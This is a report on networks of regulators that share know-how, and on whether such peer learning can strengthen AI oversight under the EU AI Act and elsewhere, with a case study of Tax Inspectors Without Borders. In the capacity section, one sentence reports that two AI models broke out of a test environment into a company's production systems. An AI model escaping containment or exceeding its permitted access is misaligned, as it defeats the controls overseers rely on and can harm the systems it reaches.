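# Peer learning networks among regulators and the capacity to oversee AI

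## What are peer learning networks of regulators, and what gap in AI oversight might they fill?

A transgovernmental network is a standing group of officials from national agencies of the same kind who deal with each other directly rather than through foreign ministries. Bank supervisors, tax administrations, medicines agencies and data protection authorities all run such networks. One of their activities is peer learning, in which officials gain skills from others who do the same job elsewhere. They go through each other's cases, spend some months in each other's offices, review each other's practice or run tests side by side.

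The European AI Board, which brings together one representative from each EU member state, offers a small example of peer learning. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, member states shared their experience with several parts of the EU's new AI law, including market surveillance, which means checking products that are already on sale. Suppose one agency has examined a program that sorts job applications. Its inspector can tell a colleague from another country things that the text of the law mostly leaves out, such as which documents to ask the vendor for, which of the vendor's answers proved unreliable when checked, and how long the work took.

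The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies public policy, defines trans-governmental networks by their "loosely-structured, peer to peer ties" and contrasts these with formal negotiation. Their members are specialist officials, typically regulators, who meet often with little supervision from foreign ministries. A one-off conference or a summit of diplomats is therefore not such a network.

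The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye introduced the idea in the 1970s, when they drew attention to direct dealings between sub-units of different governments that cabinets did not closely control. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, made it prominent around the turn of the century. In *A New World Order* (2004) she argued that states increasingly act abroad through their separate parts, with regulators dealing with regulators and judges with judges. *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000), the Carnegie Endowment's record of a May 2000 event, describes a kind of international law-making without treaties, in which members agree on practices and then adopt them at home. It compares those practices to free software that anyone can download. Regulators usually used memoranda of understanding, which are non-binding agreements between two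 or more regulators on one subject. The same record calls the memorandum of understanding the fastest-growing international legal instrument of the preceding fifteen years.

It is uncertain how many such networks exist. Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee (2018), in *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation*, gathered information for the OECD on the fields, members, structure and activities of 144 networks. These are only the networks they could find out about, and the OECD acknowledges that an exhaustive list would be hard to draw up because the networks multiply so fast. The total also doesn't show how many of the 144 teach their members anything.

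### Learning and the other things networks do

Many networks exist mainly to set standards. Members negotiate a common rule or method, and each agency then applies it at home. The International Council for Harmonisation, one of the three networks that Abbott and colleagues chose as case studies, agrees on the technical requirements that new drugs must meet. Another, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, writes principles for supervising insurers.

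Other networks exchange information about cases. For example, a securities regulator might ask its counterpart in another country for a suspect's trading records, under a memorandum of understanding that sets out how the two will handle the request.

A few networks decide cases jointly, which requires a legal basis. The best-known example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament, describes how national data protection authorities must cooperate in cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop", while a board of all the authorities can issue guidance and opinions. Eberlein and Newman (2008), in *Escaping the International Governance Dilemma?*, call such networks "incorporated" because the EU has built them into its own institutions, whereas most transgovernmental networks are not part of any such structure.

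Learning networks are the remaining kind, and few networks are only for learning. Officials who meet to negotiate a standard also learn how their colleagues work, and working on a joint case can teach them more than a seminar. The AI Board also mixes functions, though it leans towards learning. Its tasks are advisory and coordinating, and Marcelin quotes researchers who include among them "aggregating and disseminating technical and regulatory expertise among Member States".

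The distinction matters when judging whether a network worked. If two countries' rules become more alike after their officials join a network, the cause may be a negotiated standard rather than anything the officials learned. An agency can also get much better at its job while its country's rules stay as different from its neighbours' as before. To learn from each other, officials have to admit what their agencies cannot do, and they may be less willing to do so in a network where they also have to defend a national position in negotiations.

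### The gap in AI oversight

The best public record of the gap comes from the EU, because its AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates new duties that take effect on fixed dates. The law sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and gives examples of "high-risk" uses that carry heavy duties, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets credit. Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter transparency duties. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots, have their own rules. National authorities police most AI systems, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

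The AI Office got its enforcement powers over those models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Few people will use these powers. A few days before enforcement was due to begin, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that a late-September New York Times article based on more than 20 interviews put the AI safety unit at about 40. In a parliamentary reply, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that unit had over 40 staff and the whole AI Office more than 140. Agence Europe's *40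 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* adds that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The three figures are probably counts of the same unit at slightly different times, and the difference matters little.

The only explicit benchmark for whether the EU AI Office has enough staff comes from an interested party. Pour Demain, a think tank that has also campaigned for full enforcement of the AI Act, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have roughly 110 people,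 some of whom work on other parts of the Act. Besides funding, the office has had trouble filling senior posts. In 2025 it had already hired specialists from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that it still had no head for the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

The problem at the national level is more basic, since in several countries it was long unclear who the regulator was. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems once they are on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that assess high-risk systems before they reach the market. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission's public list gave a single point of contact for eight of the 27 countries. The Commission's *Market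 Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page still listed eight in April, three of them with an asterisk because the national decision was not final.

The fullest later count is a country-by-country table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. On 17 June 2026 the table showed that nine member states had named both authorities and twelve had made partial progress, with a bill, an announcement or one authority named. Six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

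Even the nine have not all settled who will supervise the Act's rules. Denmark is among them because a 2025 law named its Agency for Digital Government and two other bodies. But the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and four days later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a ministry's admission that it was still working out who would supervise them. A bill to settle the matter had lapsed with the March election, and the 2025 law presumably covers only the parts of the Act that applied earlier. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council pointed out that, in the meantime, a citizen who comes across an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

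The database in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), dated 1 September, looks more encouraging. It covers 72 bodies, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, in 30 countries (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia among the countries with a single central supervisor, although the Future of Life Institute had found no appointed authority in any of the three in June. Some of the difference may be due to progress over the summer. Some of it probably comes from counting bodies that a government has chosen but not yet formally appointed; the database has no primary legal source for 12 of its 72 entries.

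Naming an authority is easier than staffing and funding it. Germany adopted its law in June 2026, as ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported, and by late July the Federal Network Agency had taken up the central role, according to the press release *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). The agency already oversaw the EU's laws on online platforms and data sharing, and a law on political advertising is due to follow. Moraht (2026), in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("supervision without supervisors"), writes that the government plans no further posts in the agency's services and platforms area, and that the shortfall against the calculated need has become enormous. In October the government also told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the long-term organisation,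 staff or funding of Germany's new AI security institute, as the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) records.

*Article 70* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanently available staff. It also calls for the Commission to help the authorities exchange experience, so peer learning is already part of the law's design.

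Outside Europe, regulators often have lighter duties but are no better prepared. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Its highest fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the ministry promised companies a grace period of at least a year before any fines. In Malawi, one of the poorest countries in the world, the closest equivalent to an AI supervisor is the telecoms regulator, which a 2024 law also made the data protection authority. An agency that usually deals with licences and radio spectrum now also handles complaints about what programs do with personal data. As in Germany, an existing network regulator is taking on one digital law after another, but Malawi's has far fewer engineers in the country to recruit.

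A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has eased the pressure for now by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gave Brussels more time. She objects to the high-risk duties as excessive, not to a shortage of supervisors, but her point about the delay applies to supervision too. National authorities have sixteen more months to learn how to inspect systems that most of them have never inspected, and the gap will remain in December 2027 if they spend that time on something else.

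### Six parts of oversight capacity

To judge what a network can do, we need to divide "capacity" into six parts. Article 70 covers staff, skills, tools and money. A regulator also needs legal powers and, for AI in particular, access to the models themselves. A network is much more likely to help with some of these than with others.

| Part | What it means for an AI regulator | Could a network supply it? |
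|---|---|---|
| Staff | Posts, and people in them | No, though it can lend people |
| Technical skill | Knowing how to test a system, read its documentation and build a case | Yes, to staff already in post |
| Tools | Test software, data sets, checklists, templates for requests | Largely |
| Money | A budget for salaries, computing and outside experts | No, though it can save some |
| Legal powers | The right to demand, inspect, order and fine | No |
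| Access to models | Being able to examine or query the system itself | Sometimes, through a member that has it |

Staff and money are what networks most clearly cannot supply. A secondment lends a person from one agency to another, which leaves the lender short of that person until they return. If the AI Office's 36-person unit sent two people to national authorities for six months each, it would lose one person-year, nearly 3% of its annual labour, in its first year of enforcement. Networks also take up their members' time, and the officials most worth sending to a meeting tend to be the ones an agency can least spare. Sharing work can save some effort. If ten of the 41 market surveillance authorities each wanted a test for software that sorts job applications, one could develop it and the other nine could adapt it. But savings on tests would not pay for the inspectors that Germany lacks.

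Legislatures grant legal powers, so a network cannot fill a gap in a statute. It can show its members how others use a power, and what officials learn abroad may influence the next bill at home. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the breach fell into an unclear area for enforcement, according to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article. More skilful staff would have understood the incident faster but faced the same legal uncertainty. Similarly, Denmark has no inspector for the transparency rules to send to a network until a law says who supervises those rules.

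Access to models is harder to classify. A market surveillance authority can obtain documentation, data sets and source code for the AI systems it polices. For general-purpose models it depends on the Commission, which alone can enforce the rules on them. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and usually have no regulatory powers, mostly rely on agreements with the companies. A member with access could run joint tests with others or share the results, where confidentiality terms allow, but the others would gain no right of access themselves. A group of regulators that asks a company for the same thing may also get further than one small agency would alone. Access matters because so much of the present system relies on trusting what companies report. In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other groups organised an open letter to EU leaders, which objected that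 the most demanding duties in the Act depend on providers' own declarations. It asked for the capacity to check them, for instance on computing use and test results. Such checks require both access and skill, and a network could help directly only with the skill.

The case for networks is strongest for technical skill and tools. An agency that teaches a skill still has it afterwards, and copying a checklist costs almost nothing, much like the free software in the Carnegie Endowment's comparison. But tools for overseeing AI go out of date quickly. A test written for last year's models may be too easy for this year's, and a widely shared test can end up in the training data for later models, so someone has to keep rewriting the tests.

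National agencies would probably gain more from peer learning than the AI Office, whose safety unit is short of people but not obviously short of expertise. In two-thirds of the countries in Cabas Arráiz's database, enforcement is spread across existing sectoral regulators. Finland's list includes its energy authority, its transport and communications agency and its medicines agency. Such bodies know how to inspect a product, handle a complaint and defend a decision in court. Many of them presumably lack experience with AI, which colleagues can pass on. This is an inference, because the counts above are of authorities and employees and don't measure what those employees can do.

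A network may have too few people to do the teaching. Several dozen national agencies may soon help enforce the Act, while about 40 specialists have evaluated the most advanced models for the EU, and they already have full-time jobs. Agencies also differ in absorptive capacity, the skills and staff an agency must already have to use what others teach it. A network would probably do more for Finland's medicines agency, which has inspectors to send, than for an authority that has been named in a decree but not set up.

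## How does knowledge pass between regulators, and what stops it?

Some of what an experienced inspector knows can be written in a manual, including which documents she can legally demand and what a complete file contains. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone who has it. She may sense from a vendor's third vague answer that nobody ran the test, yet struggle to explain how she could tell. Regulators can pass on both kinds of knowledge through several channels. Those that carry the most tacit knowledge tend to take the most staff time, and every channel requires something of the receiving agency.

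### From a manual to a shared case

Written guidance is the cheapest channel, because an agency that has already written a manual can send it to fifty others at almost no cost. Slaughter noted in *A New World Order* (2004) that the environmental enforcement network founded by the US and Dutch agencies put training videos and enforcement principles on its website. But readers have to know the job already to use such guidance. The instruction "Check that the training data are representative" is almost useless to someone who has never examined a data set.

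Members of the European Platform of Regulatory Authorities (EPRA), a loose network of broadcasting regulators, file activity reports twice a year. In *How does knowledge circulate in a regulatory network?* (2017), the political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos thought it unrealistic to expect many people to read them. The network's online forum worked better at least once. A Cypriot official posted a question there and got in touch with the Hungarian agency, and the two cooperated because both depended on the same company, Nielsen.

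Workshops let people ask questions and hear about cases that nobody would put in writing, but they require trainers to spend time and travel. Around 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, ran two annual institutes that trained hundreds of foreign regulators, and the US Environmental Protection Agency offered them over 20 courses. Attendance is easy to count, but it is much harder to find out what people learned.

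In a rare direct observation, Papadopoulos joined the Swiss delegation at an EPRA meeting near Brussels in October 2011, where 45 countries were represented. Delegates worked through five legal puzzles that were presented as fictitious, though some closely resembled real disputes. The organisers kept no minutes so that people could speak freely, but a few agencies still did much of the talking, above all the British and French. A Czech participant explained that large regulators can free someone to specialise in network business. Papadopoulos suspected that the people who most needed to learn might lack the expertise to apply the lessons or the language skills to follow the debate. Delegates who don't run their agencies may also fail to get lessons across to those who do. He observed only one meeting of one loose network, and he didn't measure what anyone did differently afterwards.

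A secondment lasts long enough for an official to pick up habits as well as rules. US antitrust authorities have stationed staff abroad for months or even years, in countries from Poland to New Zealand. The lending agency loses a worker, and the host needs a functioning unit for the visitor to join. Writing about academics in British ministries, the think tank Institute for Government separates secondments that fill a capacity gap from those that train permanent staff. Only the second kind leaves the skill behind when the visitor goes. *Building intergovernmental capability through secondments* (Taylor, Kaizuka and colleagues, 2026) draws on Japan, which has a legal framework for moving staff between levels of government, and concludes that predictable and reciprocal exchanges can strengthen capability. However, *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), which compares how the United States, China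 and France learn about AI, finds that nobody has assessed whether US public bodies retain expertise after a project ends.

Working together on a live case probably passes on tacit knowledge best, because the learner watches the expert make real decisions and then takes over some of them. Norway's development agency, Norad, built its Corruption Hunter Network partly on this kind of work. The network has a core of about 20 people, mostly prosecutors of large corruption cases, who meet twice a year behind closed doors. *Could support to ACA networks be more effective than to individual agencies?*, a U4 study of networks of anti-corruption authorities (ACAs), reports that a good number of members have helped others unpaid, with Norad covering only their expenses. One member said that without the network "we would never have been able to win this case". The study's author, who has taken part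 in the meetings, concedes that it is difficult to give hard evidence of benefits due to the network alone.

This help takes a lot of work, since an expert may spend weeks on a single case. Macknight, reporting on a roundtable of firms, non-profits and researchers who work with financial regulators, writes that many worthwhile forms of assistance are too labour-intensive to deliver easily at scale. The receiving agency also needs an open case for the expert to work on, which an AI authority lacks until it begins its first investigation. It must have the legal power to pursue that case and staff who will still be there for the next one.

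In a joint inspection or test, two agencies examine the same product together or run the same test in parallel. Each sees how the other reaches a verdict, and a disagreement can reveal a judgement that neither had written down. Both agencies need to commit staff time and have legal permission to show each other confidential material. An agency without its own testers will mostly watch. Concerns about sovereignty can also hinder cooperation. At the EPRA meeting, a participant from Luxembourg complained that the French-speaking Belgian regulator was intruding in domestic matters, and that his authority did not have to answer to a foreign regulator.

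Peer review, in which officials from other countries formally assess an agency, can teach both sides, since the reviewers see another office from the inside. It takes up reviewers' time and requires an agreed standard. National human rights institutions use the Paris Principles of 1993, and by May 2019 a subcommittee of their global alliance had found 79 of 123 institutions fully compliant. But those principles mostly concern an institution's mandate, independence and resources, which a reviewer can largely check on paper, and it is harder to judge whether an inspector asks good questions. A review also works only if the people reviewed care about the result, and EPRA's chair said categorically that its members feel no obligation to one another.

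Shared tools, such as test software or a template for requesting documents, have some know-how built in, so the user doesn't need all of it. They are easy to copy, but someone must still be able to use them and notice when a result makes no sense.

Setting up a body where officials meet does not automatically open any of these channels. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) draws this distinction for the EU AI Act, separating structures designed for oversight and coordination from mechanisms that gather and circulate evidence from practice.

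### When sharing a test saves money

Suppose *n* agencies each need a method for testing software that sorts job applications. Developing it costs *F*. An agency that receives the method from someone else must still adapt it to its own law and language, at a cost of *a*. The network that passes it around has an overhead of *C* for a secretariat, meetings and travel. If every agency works alone, the total bill is *nF*. If they share, and for simplicity all of them pay for some adaptation, it is *F + na + C*. Sharing is cheaper when

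The inequality *F + na + C < nF* means *n > (F + C) / (F − a)* when *a* is smaller than *F*.

In an invented example, *F* is €200,000, *a* is €40,000 and *C* is €300,000. The threshold is 500,000 divided by 160,000, or about 3.1, so four agencies are enough for working together to save money. Ten agencies would spend €2 million separately and €900,000 together.

The saving is sensitive to *a*. If adaptation costs €150,000, the threshold rises to exactly ten members and the same ten agencies save nothing. At €180,000, the network would need more than 25 members to save money, and once adaptation costs as much as development, no number is enough. Adaptation will also cost some agencies more than others, because the cost depends on their absorptive capacity. An authority with no testers has to hire or train one before it can adapt anything. It probably couldn't have developed the method alone,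 so its choice is between paying for the shared version and not testing. The network can therefore be very useful to such an agency even if it saves no money.

Now suppose that only *m* of the members split the development cost and the overhead, while every member pays for its own adaptation. A paying member spends *(F + C)/m + a*, which is less than it would spend alone only if *m > (F + C) / (F − a)*. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to the number of payers. With three payers among ten members, each payer spends about €207,000, more than the €200,000 it would cost to work alone, while the other seven members spend €40,000 each. The group still saves €1.1 million, but the three payers have a reason to leave, and if they do, there is nothing to share.

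If the network produces three methods for the same €300,000 overhead, each method's share is €100,000 and two payers are enough. This hypothetical overhead is high compared with some real ones. The East African Association of Anti-Corruption Authorities charges each of its eight members $15,000 a year, and the resulting $120,000 pays for its secretariat and annual meetings. Its continent-wide counterpart had a budget of $162,000 in 2015, which U4 says was too little for everything it had planned.

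### Why strong agencies teach

Some of the agencies with the most to teach have taught for decades at their own expense, although the calculation above suggests they should lose interest first. In a study that Slaughter builds on, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala examined networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators and explained this teaching by what the teacher gains. A strong foreign authority with compatible rules extends the reach of the agency that trained it. For example, the SEC can more easily pursue a fraud that runs through another country if a competent regulator there recognises the same offence.

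Raustiala calls the result "regulatory export", the movement of rules, practices and whole institutional designs from stronger to weaker states. Drawing on the economics of network effects, he argues that a regulatory model, like a telephone, becomes more useful to each user as more adopt it. He also found that networks can build capacity in weak states. The influence sometimes extends to legal powers. When a foreign authority lacked the power to do what an SEC agreement required, the SEC generally asked it to obtain legislation.

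Some regulators actively seek training from their foreign peers. Slaughter describes US agencies flooded with requests for it, many from countries that were building a regulatory system from scratch and wanted a model. Officials may also want the network itself. IIC's *Paper Looks at Goals of Informal Regulator Networks* (2019) summarises a study by Francesca Pia Vantaggiato, who interviewed 20 people about the network of Mediterranean energy regulators. She found that regulators set up networks to move discussion from venues dominated by policymakers to ones where they share control of the agenda only with their peers.

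Slaughter's account is stronger on why some regulators teach others than on whether the teaching works. She acknowledges that nobody can systematically support such claims of impact, because networks differ so much, and that she is generalising from clusters of examples. Most of her examples describe what the teaching agency did, and few include a measure of what the other agency could do before and after.

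### Learning, or copying what others have

An agency may adopt a foreign practice without learning anything. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012) reviews four mechanisms that political scientists use to explain how policies spread between countries. Governments learn when they use other countries' experience to estimate what a policy will do. They compete when they react to others' policies to attract or keep business. They are coerced when a stronger state or lender makes the policy a condition of something they want. They emulate when they adopt a policy because it seems like what a proper government does, whatever its effects. A country might set up an AI regulator for any of these reasons, and the founding law could be worded the same way in each case.

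Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, in the *Conclusion* to their book on the spread of democracy and free markets, review statistical tests of four ways policies spread between countries: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. The tests, which covered tax cuts, privatisation, investment treaties, women's rights and other reforms, strongly supported competition and emulation. Coercion and learning did not seem particularly important overall, although some chapters found signs of learning. In one of them, evidence that cutting the public workforce had helped an economy encouraged other countries to do the same, but evidence that it had not helped did not discourage them.

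Gilardi, writing a few years later, finds more support for the idea that governments learn from each other. He cites several studies in which governments were more likely to adopt a policy that had succeeded elsewhere. But they learned selectively. Chile's bold pension privatisation of 1981 impressed its neighbours partly because savings rose afterwards, though the rise was later found to be mainly due to other causes. These studies cover government decisions rather than how inspectors get better at their work, so they give only indirect evidence about peer learning. They are still a reason not to treat adoption as proof of learning. In one study Gilardi reviews, trade with countries that protect labour rights led to better protection at home, but the effect was stronger on the laws than on their implementation.

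Laws can improve faster than practice in any field, and *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) builds a theory of failed reform on that gap. It calls it "isomorphic mimicry" when organisations adopt the outward form of successful ones elsewhere and so hide the fact that they don't function. This need not be deliberate deceit. Donors and governments reward visible reforms such as a new law, a new unit or a best-practice manual, and an agency that supplies them can survive without doing its job. Outsiders then often give it tasks that are too complex too soon, because it looks capable. The paper calls this "premature load bearing" and argues that it undermines the local learning that might have made the agency work.

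Borrowing a solution from elsewhere works when the problem has a universal technical answer, such as a vaccine. It fails for services that depend on many discretionary decisions made face to face, where people have to work out much of the solution again each time. AI oversight includes both kinds of work. A script that checks whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine should transfer fairly well. But deciding whether a company's account of its risk management is believable depends on an official's judgement, and a template could even make things worse by letting her tick boxes instead of using that judgement.

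Their evidence comes from development aid to very weak states, and most agencies due to enforce the EU's AI Act are far stronger. Still, something similar seems to happen in well-resourced fields. Participants in the roundtable that Macknight describes spoke of "innovation theatre" among financial regulators, and partly blamed the regulators' tendency to copy each other on how little they share about what went wrong. Critics punish regulators publicly for failures and rarely praise them when things run smoothly, so regulators have good reason to publish only their successes. One remedy is to hold private meetings without minutes. Another is to ask an agency for evidence that it works, such as how many investigations it has finished and how many of its decisions survived appeal.

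Agencies can also learn from a foreign approach without copying it. Slaughter calls this "informed divergence," in which officials study the other approach, keep their own, and better understand why they are keeping it.

### When members want different things

The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier sees politics as a deeper obstacle than ignorance, cost or appearances. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a summary of his longer article written for the law blog Opinio Juris, he argues that regulators answer to people at home and cannot simply pursue the best policy for the world. When a common standard would burden one country more than another, specialised officials have little to offer in compensation. A bank supervisor, for example, can't promise a concession on fishing rights. The members then weaken the standard, or powerful states impose theirs. Once a standard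 is agreed, nobody in the network can stop a member from backing out.

Verdier tested this on networks in banking, securities and antitrust. The networks did fairly well where interests converged, for example in coordinating action against securities fraud among developed markets or reducing delays in reviews of international mergers. They struggled with bank capital rules, where national regulators gradually gave their own banks looser treatment, and with offshore financial centres that attract business through light rules.

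*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a blog post defending networks against Verdier, questions whether they fail more often than treaties and courts, which states also ignore, and treats solving coordination problems as a legitimate role. It concedes that the main financial networks did very little in the 2008 crisis. In *Coordination and Conflict*, Ahdieh (2015) argues that Verdier and others wrongly divide cases into agreement, where networks help, and conflict, where they can't. Two countries may each prefer their own format for reporting AI incidents but still prefer a common format to none. Both gain from settling on one, and a network can help them do it. Ahdieh does not say that networks will always manage this, and his argument is weakest where a country benefits from having no effective rule at all.

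Most of this dispute concerns common standards. Teaching a skill is usually easier, since an inspector who learns to read a model's documentation takes nothing away from the colleague who taught her. But conflicting interests can still get in the way. A government that attracts companies by supervising them lightly has little reason to want better inspectors. A regulator may also use what it learns against companies from the country that taught it. The EU came to accept much of the American approach to antitrust, and the European Commission then used its own antitrust law to block a merger between two US companies, General Electric and Honeywell. Countries that host large AI developers may therefore hesitate to show other regulators exactly how to investigate those developers.

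### What keeps a network alive

Working relationships take years to form, so a network has to last to pass on much tacit knowledge, and many networks do not last. U4 examined 12 networks of anti-corruption authorities but had the least evidence on those that failed, because they rarely answered. A questionnaire to ten networks and a survey of their members brought 24 replies, 14 of them from members of a single European network.

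The networks most prone to lapse relied on members taking turns as host. When one member failed to convene a meeting, activity stopped, and it could take years for another to restart it. A West African network was inactive from 2011 to 2014 for this reason. The networks for southern and central Africa also rotated their chairs, and as of early 2020 they appeared to have been inactive for at least three and two years respectively. A permanent secretariat avoids the problem but needs steady funding. The East African association received about $12 million from Sweden's aid agency between 2012 and 2014 and signed a further $20 million contract in September 2014. Six months later the agency ended its support over alleged deficiencies in the secretariat, and activities lapsed. Uganda's anti-corruption office paid for an emergency meeting, after which the members raised their fee to $15,000 each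 and the network recovered.

U4 concludes that a permanent secretariat and varied funding, with a strong base in membership fees, appear to be necessary for such a network to last, and that a secretariat matters even more when members aim to learn together. The funding condition may be too strict, since Norad's Corruption Hunter Network had met twice a year for almost 15 years with a single funder and no fees. A long-term donor may work as well as varied funding, though members can't know in advance how long a donor will stay. U4 also limits its claim to how long networks last, and a well-funded secretariat could run annual conferences for decades without improving anyone's investigations.

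Networks also compete for the same officials. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania each belong to at least four anti-corruption networks. *Transnational Networks and Domestic Agencies* (van der Heijden, 2020) reports that some national food safety authorities list up to ten international platforms. Van der Heijden points out that agencies may be unsure which forums to put first. He adds that the particular colleagues an agency is closely connected to probably influence it more than the network as a whole does. If so, a small regulator with one person to spare would do better to send her to the same working group for three years than to ten annual meetings.

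## Do tax inspectors learn from working with foreign colleagues?

Researchers can study whether officials learn from shared cases more easily in tax than in most fields, because foreign auditors have joined local ones on live audits in dozens of countries and the results are measured in dollars. Most of this work concerns multinational companies.

Companies in the same multinational group trade goods, loans and brand rights with each other, and the prices they set for these internal deals are called transfer prices. A group can cut its tax bill by setting prices that let it report more of its profit in a low-tax country, so tax law generally requires the prices that unrelated companies would have agreed on.

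An auditor who applies that rule has to estimate a price for a deal that was never made on the open market. Suppose a mining subsidiary pays its parent company 8% interest on a loan. To challenge the rate, the auditor has to find comparable loans, decide which differences matter, and work out whether an independent lender would have lent that much. The company has probably paid specialists to prepare an answer to each point. Auditors need practice to know which answers to question, and an office that has never issued a transfer pricing assessment has nobody who can teach them.

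Tax Research UK's *In praise of Tax Inspectors Without Borders* (2019) describes what John Christensen of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, heard from African tax officials in 2005 and 2006. By his account, an auditor with three or four years' experience could face half a dozen top tax lawyers and accountants. Christensen added that the relevant accounts never reached the auditor, a problem that training can't fix. He proposed sending experienced inspectors abroad, under a name borrowed from Doctors Without Borders. The OECD and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) formally launched Tax Inspectors Without Borders in July 2015.

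### An expert beside the auditor

A tax administration that wants help applies to the programme's secretariat, which looks for an expert who knows the industry or the type of case. The expert then advises the local team throughout a real audit, from choosing which company to examine to answering its appeal, while the local officials run the case. Goulder (2019), in *Does the World Need Tax Inspectors Without Borders?*, mentions one programme that concealed the company's identity even from the expert, to protect confidential tax data.

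OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders Annual Report* (2026) counts 165 programmes in 71 jurisdictions by the end of 2025, 51 of them still running. Tax administrations in about 32 countries lend experts and have supported nearly 60% of the programmes. The rest mostly rely on retired officials, industry specialists and a roster of accredited experts. Some of those programmes are closer to consultancy than to peer learning, though people on the roster may have done the same job as the officials they advise. Richard Llaque was on the Peruvian team that received help in the initiative's first years, and he has advised other administrations since 2024.

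A programme usually lasts one to two years, but the expert may spend only a few weeks of that in the country. Lesotho's auditors had one visit in 2025 and otherwise worked with their expert online. Polish experts visited Bhutan twice between 2023 and the end of 2025. Some programmes involve no live case. In North Macedonia, an OECD expert spent four days teaching 19 officials about a new minimum tax on multinationals, and another expert helped the finance ministry draft bylaws and tax forms.

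Individual cases suggest that auditors learned something. In Seychelles, 12 auditors completed 20 audits in under two years with Indian support, and the country issued its first transfer pricing assessment. Georgia's administration finished 25 audits, wrote an internal manual and set up two courses. Teaching by local officials is stronger evidence of learning than a first assessment, because the foreign expert may have done the hardest part of the assessment. In Azerbaijan, experienced local auditors now help to train new ones, and Egypt, which hosted its first programme in 2017, joined the administrations that lend experts in June 2025.

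Zambia's record is harder to interpret. It also began lending experts in 2025, but two audit programmes were still running in its own offices at the end of that year, after five earlier ones. Its auditors may have moved on to harder subjects, or the earlier lessons may not have lasted.

### What 125 to 1 implies

According to OECD/UNDP, the programmes have helped governments collect an additional $2.72 billion in tax and assess $7.67 billion, and have raised $125 for every dollar invested. About $2.2 billion of the tax was collected in Africa.

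| Region | Programmes | Assessed ($ million) | Collected ($ million) | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 96 | 5,450 | 2,200 | 40% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 22 | 1,000 | 318 | 32% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 334 | 79 | 24% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 880 | 122 | 14% |
| All | 165 | 7,670 | 2,720 | 35% |

An assessment is a tax office's view of what a company owes. The company can appeal, settle for less or win in court, and a dispute that began in 2024 may not end until the 2030s. South African officials helped Eswatini with criminal tax cases. The estimated liability in five cases sent for prosecution is $6.14 million, and the authorities have so far frozen or seized about $108,000. Those cases are still open, so the gap may narrow.

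The programmes also helped auditors disallow $2.53 billion in losses that companies had hoped to set against future profits. At a tax rate of 25%, this would bring in at most about $630 million in revenue, and only if the companies make enough profit to have used the losses.

The ratio implies a total cost of about $22 million, or some $130,000 per programme. That seems low for one or two years of specialist help. OECD/UNDP do not explain what the cost includes, and it matters a great deal whether it covers the salaries of the officials governments lend.

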